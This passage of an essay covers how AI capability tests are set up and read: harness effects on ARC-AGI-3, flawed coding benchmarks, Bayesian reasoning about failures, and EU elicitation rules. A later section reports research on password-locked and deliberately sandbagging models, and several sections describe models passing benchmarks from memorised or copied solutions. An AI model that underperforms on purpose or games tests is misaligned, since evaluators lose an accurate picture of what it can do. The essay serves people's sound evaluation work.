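ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and the score compares the number of actions the player took with the number people needed. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in one set-up and 70.3% in another, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The 100% also appears in the official results of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark.

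The set-ups differ mainly in memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard program discarded a model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time, and the oldest moves disappeared once the record grew too long. The adapted program kept the reasoning and summarised the record when it got long. With those two changes, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and wrote about a sixth as much text.

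ARC Prize found the same effect in its own tests, which matters because OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that the previous version of Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up for about $26,000, and 99.9% in the adapted one for about $19,000. With its reasoning effort set to none, it still scored 96.7% in the adapted set-up, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The more expensive test produced the lower score, so a bigger budget would have been a poor substitute for letting the model keep what it had already worked out.

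The choice of set-up can also reverse a ranking. Faisal gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 81.2% in the standard set-up, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, presumably with an adapted program of its own, which puts it slightly behind Astra. When the 99.9% first came out, many reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a score from the standard set-up. TNW, a technology news site, later pointed out that it had made this comparison in its own coverage.

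The standard set-up is useful because it runs every developer's model in the same simple program. But the adapted score is the better measure of capability, since OpenAI's customers can switch on both settings.

### One prompt, a long computation

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

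These interactions were very brief if measured by what a person typed. But the number of prompts doesn't indicate how much computing went into an answer, and a single result can take a great deal. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). If all of them ran throughout, that is 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for a single agent.

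When Bowman wrote his essay, chatbots began replying almost at once, so a short exchange normally involved little computation. A person can now type one request and leave a model to work for days, so the length of the conversation no longer shows how thorough a trial was. A single trial can still mislead, however long it runs. OpenAI reported progress on only about 9% of the 4,000 problems, so someone who tested the model on one of them at random would probably have seen it fail.

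## What a failed or successful test shows

A failure on one of those 4,000 open problems would be weak evidence against OpenAI's model, because an excellent mathematician would also fail on nearly all of them. A test result is informative to the extent that models with and without the skill would get different results. Bowman thought that good results on well-designed measures were much more reliable than bad results, and a short calculation shows when that holds.

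### A calculation with invented numbers

As an invented example, suppose 100 of 200 models have a particular skill, and a tester gives each model one quick trial. Of the 100 models with the skill, 40 fail anyway, perhaps because the prompt didn't suit them. Of the 100 without it, 98 fail and two pass by chance.

Before the trial, a model picked at random has a 50% chance of having the skill. If it fails, the chance falls to 40 / (40 + 98), or 29%. If it passes, the chance rises to 60 / (60 + 2), or 97%. A pass is much stronger evidence than a failure because capable models pass 30 times as often as incapable ones, while incapable models fail only about two and a half times as often as capable ones. A tester who was 90% sure a model had the skill should still be 79% sure after seeing it fail.

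The asymmetry depends heavily on how rarely incapable models pass. If 30 of the incapable models pass because the answer was in their training text, a success raises the chance that a model is capable to only 67%.

| Invented case | Chance of the skill after one failure | Chance of the skill after one success |
|---|---|---|
| Quick trial: 40% of capable models fail, 2% of incapable ones pass | 29% | 97% |
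| Quick trial: 40% of capable models fail, 30% of incapable ones pass from memory | 36% | 67% |
| Thorough test: 5% of capable models fail, 2% of incapable ones pass | 5% | 98% |

Repeating the quick trial helps only if the failures are independent. If they are, three failures in a row lower the chance that the model is capable to about 6%. But if the 40 capable models failed because the trial lacked a tool they needed, they will fail every time, and the chance after three failures is still about 30%.

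Real failures do share causes. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 reported problems from open-source Python projects. The model writes a fix for each problem, and hidden automatic tests check whether it works. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found that 59.4% of these problems had faults in the tests or the description that made the problem extremely hard or impossible to solve. One set of tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. Another 64 runs would mostly have added failures of the same kind. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 struggled with, but it amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems.

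### Successes that mislead

OpenAI also found that some successes on this benchmark came from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then probed one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. OpenAI did not estimate how many passes came from memory, so there is no measured figure to replace the invented 30%.

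A success can also be real but narrower than it looks. In August 2025, METR had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the project developers' own tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 solutions by hand and judged that none was ready to be added to the project as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but none of those four included adequate tests of its own, and one had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that the passing solutions would need another 26 minutes of human work on average. The sample is tiny, both projects have strict standards, and the reviewers were not the original developers.

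METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is stronger evidence. Four maintainers, who decide which pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes) a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. They also rejected about a third of a set of human-written solutions, all of which the projects had accepted. After METR corrected for this, the models' scores were still 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the automatic one.

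The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults in their code, so it does not treat the maintainers' rejections as a limit on what the models can do. The benchmark score made the code look more useful than it was, but the same models may have been able to write better code than the maintainers saw if a reviewer had given them a comment or two.

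In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but it withdrew the advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have tests that reject correct solutions, and others have tests that incomplete solutions can pass. Human reviewers considered the second problem the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. McFadyen and colleagues used the same benchmark in their budget experiments, so broken tasks may partly explain why extra tokens helped so little there.

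### When a failure counts

An obvious objection to Bowman is that his argument excuses every failure, so no test could ever show that a model lacks a skill.

The thorough test in the table is an answer to this. If only 5% of capable models would fail it, one failure lowers the chance of the skill from 50% to 5%. That is enough for most decisions, though it isn't proof. A tester can also make a narrower claim, such as "a skilled attacker with this budget would not get it to work". This is easier to support than "the model can't do it", and is often what a decision depends on. However, it is hard to know whether capable models would fail a given test 5% of the time or 40%.

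It helps to decide in advance which failures to excuse. Guidance from METR (2024) separates "spurious" failures from "real" ones. The evaluator corrects spurious failures even in the final test, for example by repairing the fault and running the task again. The software errors that interrupted Starace's GAIA runs would presumably count as spurious. For real failures, the evaluator makes a good-faith effort to improve the agent on a separate set of practice tasks, and any real failures in the final test then count against the model. This limits which failures can be excused, although someone still has to judge how much practice is enough.

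Researchers can also test a method for finding hidden abilities by planting one in a model and seeing whether the method reveals it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do well at a task only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password.

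Under one proposed distinction, a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* it if it does so under some reasonable prompt. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the skill itself. For example, it can ask the model to act as a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary.

Further training often revealed abilities that prompts had missed. On tasks with long written answers, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one type of problem could also recover hidden performance on others. When the examples were often wrong, or the model couldn't imitate them well, training recovered only part of the hidden performance, however many examples were used. The method therefore works best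 when testers can supply good answers, which is harder when the model's hidden skill exceeds their own.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training on one correct demonstration restored the full performance of models that were deliberately underperforming, whereas prompting was unreliable. But training also raised the scores of some models that weren't underperforming deliberately, so an improvement after training doesn't prove that a model was hiding a skill.

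Tests like these can estimate how often a search misses a skill the model has, which a tester needs to know to interpret a failure. But the estimate may be too low for natural cases. Greenblatt and colleagues used fairly small models, and a lock that researchers train into a model on purpose may be easier to remove than one that arises by accident. Their training methods also can't measure how much a model would gain from tools or a better scaffold.

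### The models behind published findings

Most people learn what AI can do from other people's tests. Bowman's 2021 complaint about outdated models rested on a sample of ten papers. In *Frontier Lag* (2026), Gringras and Salahshoor made a similar complaint after auditing 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that tested named language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. They used a language model to classify the papers and checked samples of its classifications by hand.

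For 12,668 of the papers, the best model tested could be compared with the best one publicly available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points behind Claude Opus 4.5, a later and larger model.

Gringras and Salahshoor also estimated that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. Many papers leave out settings that can change a result considerably. Of the full texts on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on. Of those on models that can use tools, only 5.6% stated whether the model had access to any.

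The median gap of 10.45 points is much less certain than it looks, because its size depends largely on assumptions about test dates and model versions. Only 18.4% of the full texts give the date of testing, so for most papers Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that it took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median to 14.84, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that state their test date and whose models could be scored, the median is 3.52. Those papers may be more careful than average in other ways, so 3.52 could be too low for the literature as a whole. The audit also treats an unspecified "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5. When Gringras and Salahshoor guessed the version from the date instead, the median fell to 9.01. The gap is positive under every assumption they tried.

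The audit did not re-run any of the studies, so it can't show how many conclusions a newer model would overturn. The auditors had expected papers with negative conclusions to test models further behind the best available, but they found no such difference. This counts against the simple explanation that researchers report failures because they test old models. Even so, as Bowman noted in 2021, reported failures go out of date faster than successes.

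### What testers should report

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist. They think its core would take about two sentences in most papers, stating the exact model version, the class of models the conclusions cover and, where relevant, whether reasoning was on. Readers could then see what a study tested, though a fully documented test can still be a poor one.

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises a checklist on test quality that the institute wrote for its own researchers. They should set a baseline, run a pilot study, avoid leaks between practice and test data, fix glaring failures, check that the model has suitable tools and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They report both failed and successful experiments so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and says current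 methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. In July 2026, NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, published guidance for outside evaluators that also includes elicitation experiments in test planning.

A score at a single token budget doesn't show whether the model would have done better with more tokens. Testers can show this by plotting the success rate at several budgets. In the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, the curve would be flat for HealthBench and still rising for TerminalBench. A flat curve is better evidence of a limit than a single low score, at least for that scaffold and prompt. Readers can also use the curve to find the success rate at their own budget. Plotting it need not take much extra compute, because testers can often use one set of long runs and note how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. This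 works only if the model doesn't adjust its pace to the budget.

The European Union has gone further by including elicitation in its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the July 2025 code as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed just the safety chapter. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

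The safety chapter, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation when they test for serious risks. At a minimum, they must match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and give the model the kind of tools and scaffold it would have in expected use. This answers how much effort is enough more practically than Bowman does, although a developer still has to judge how skilled those people are.

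The code also says that evaluators should have enough time, at least 20 business days for most tests, and enough computing power for long runs and repeats. They should also have engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. The developer must report how it elicited the model's capabilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must update the report if new tools, further training or more computing power materially change what the model can do and so undermine its case that the risks are acceptable.

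The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' disclosures with these requirements. At least one developer had reported flexible token limits in its hacking tests and results across five attempts in some weapons-related tests.

The AI Act's rules for these models became enforceable for new models in August 2026 and will become enforceable for existing ones in August 2027, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. But developers send the full reports to the Commission's AI Office, so someone who reads a score in a launch announcement may still not learn what prompts, tools and budget produced it.
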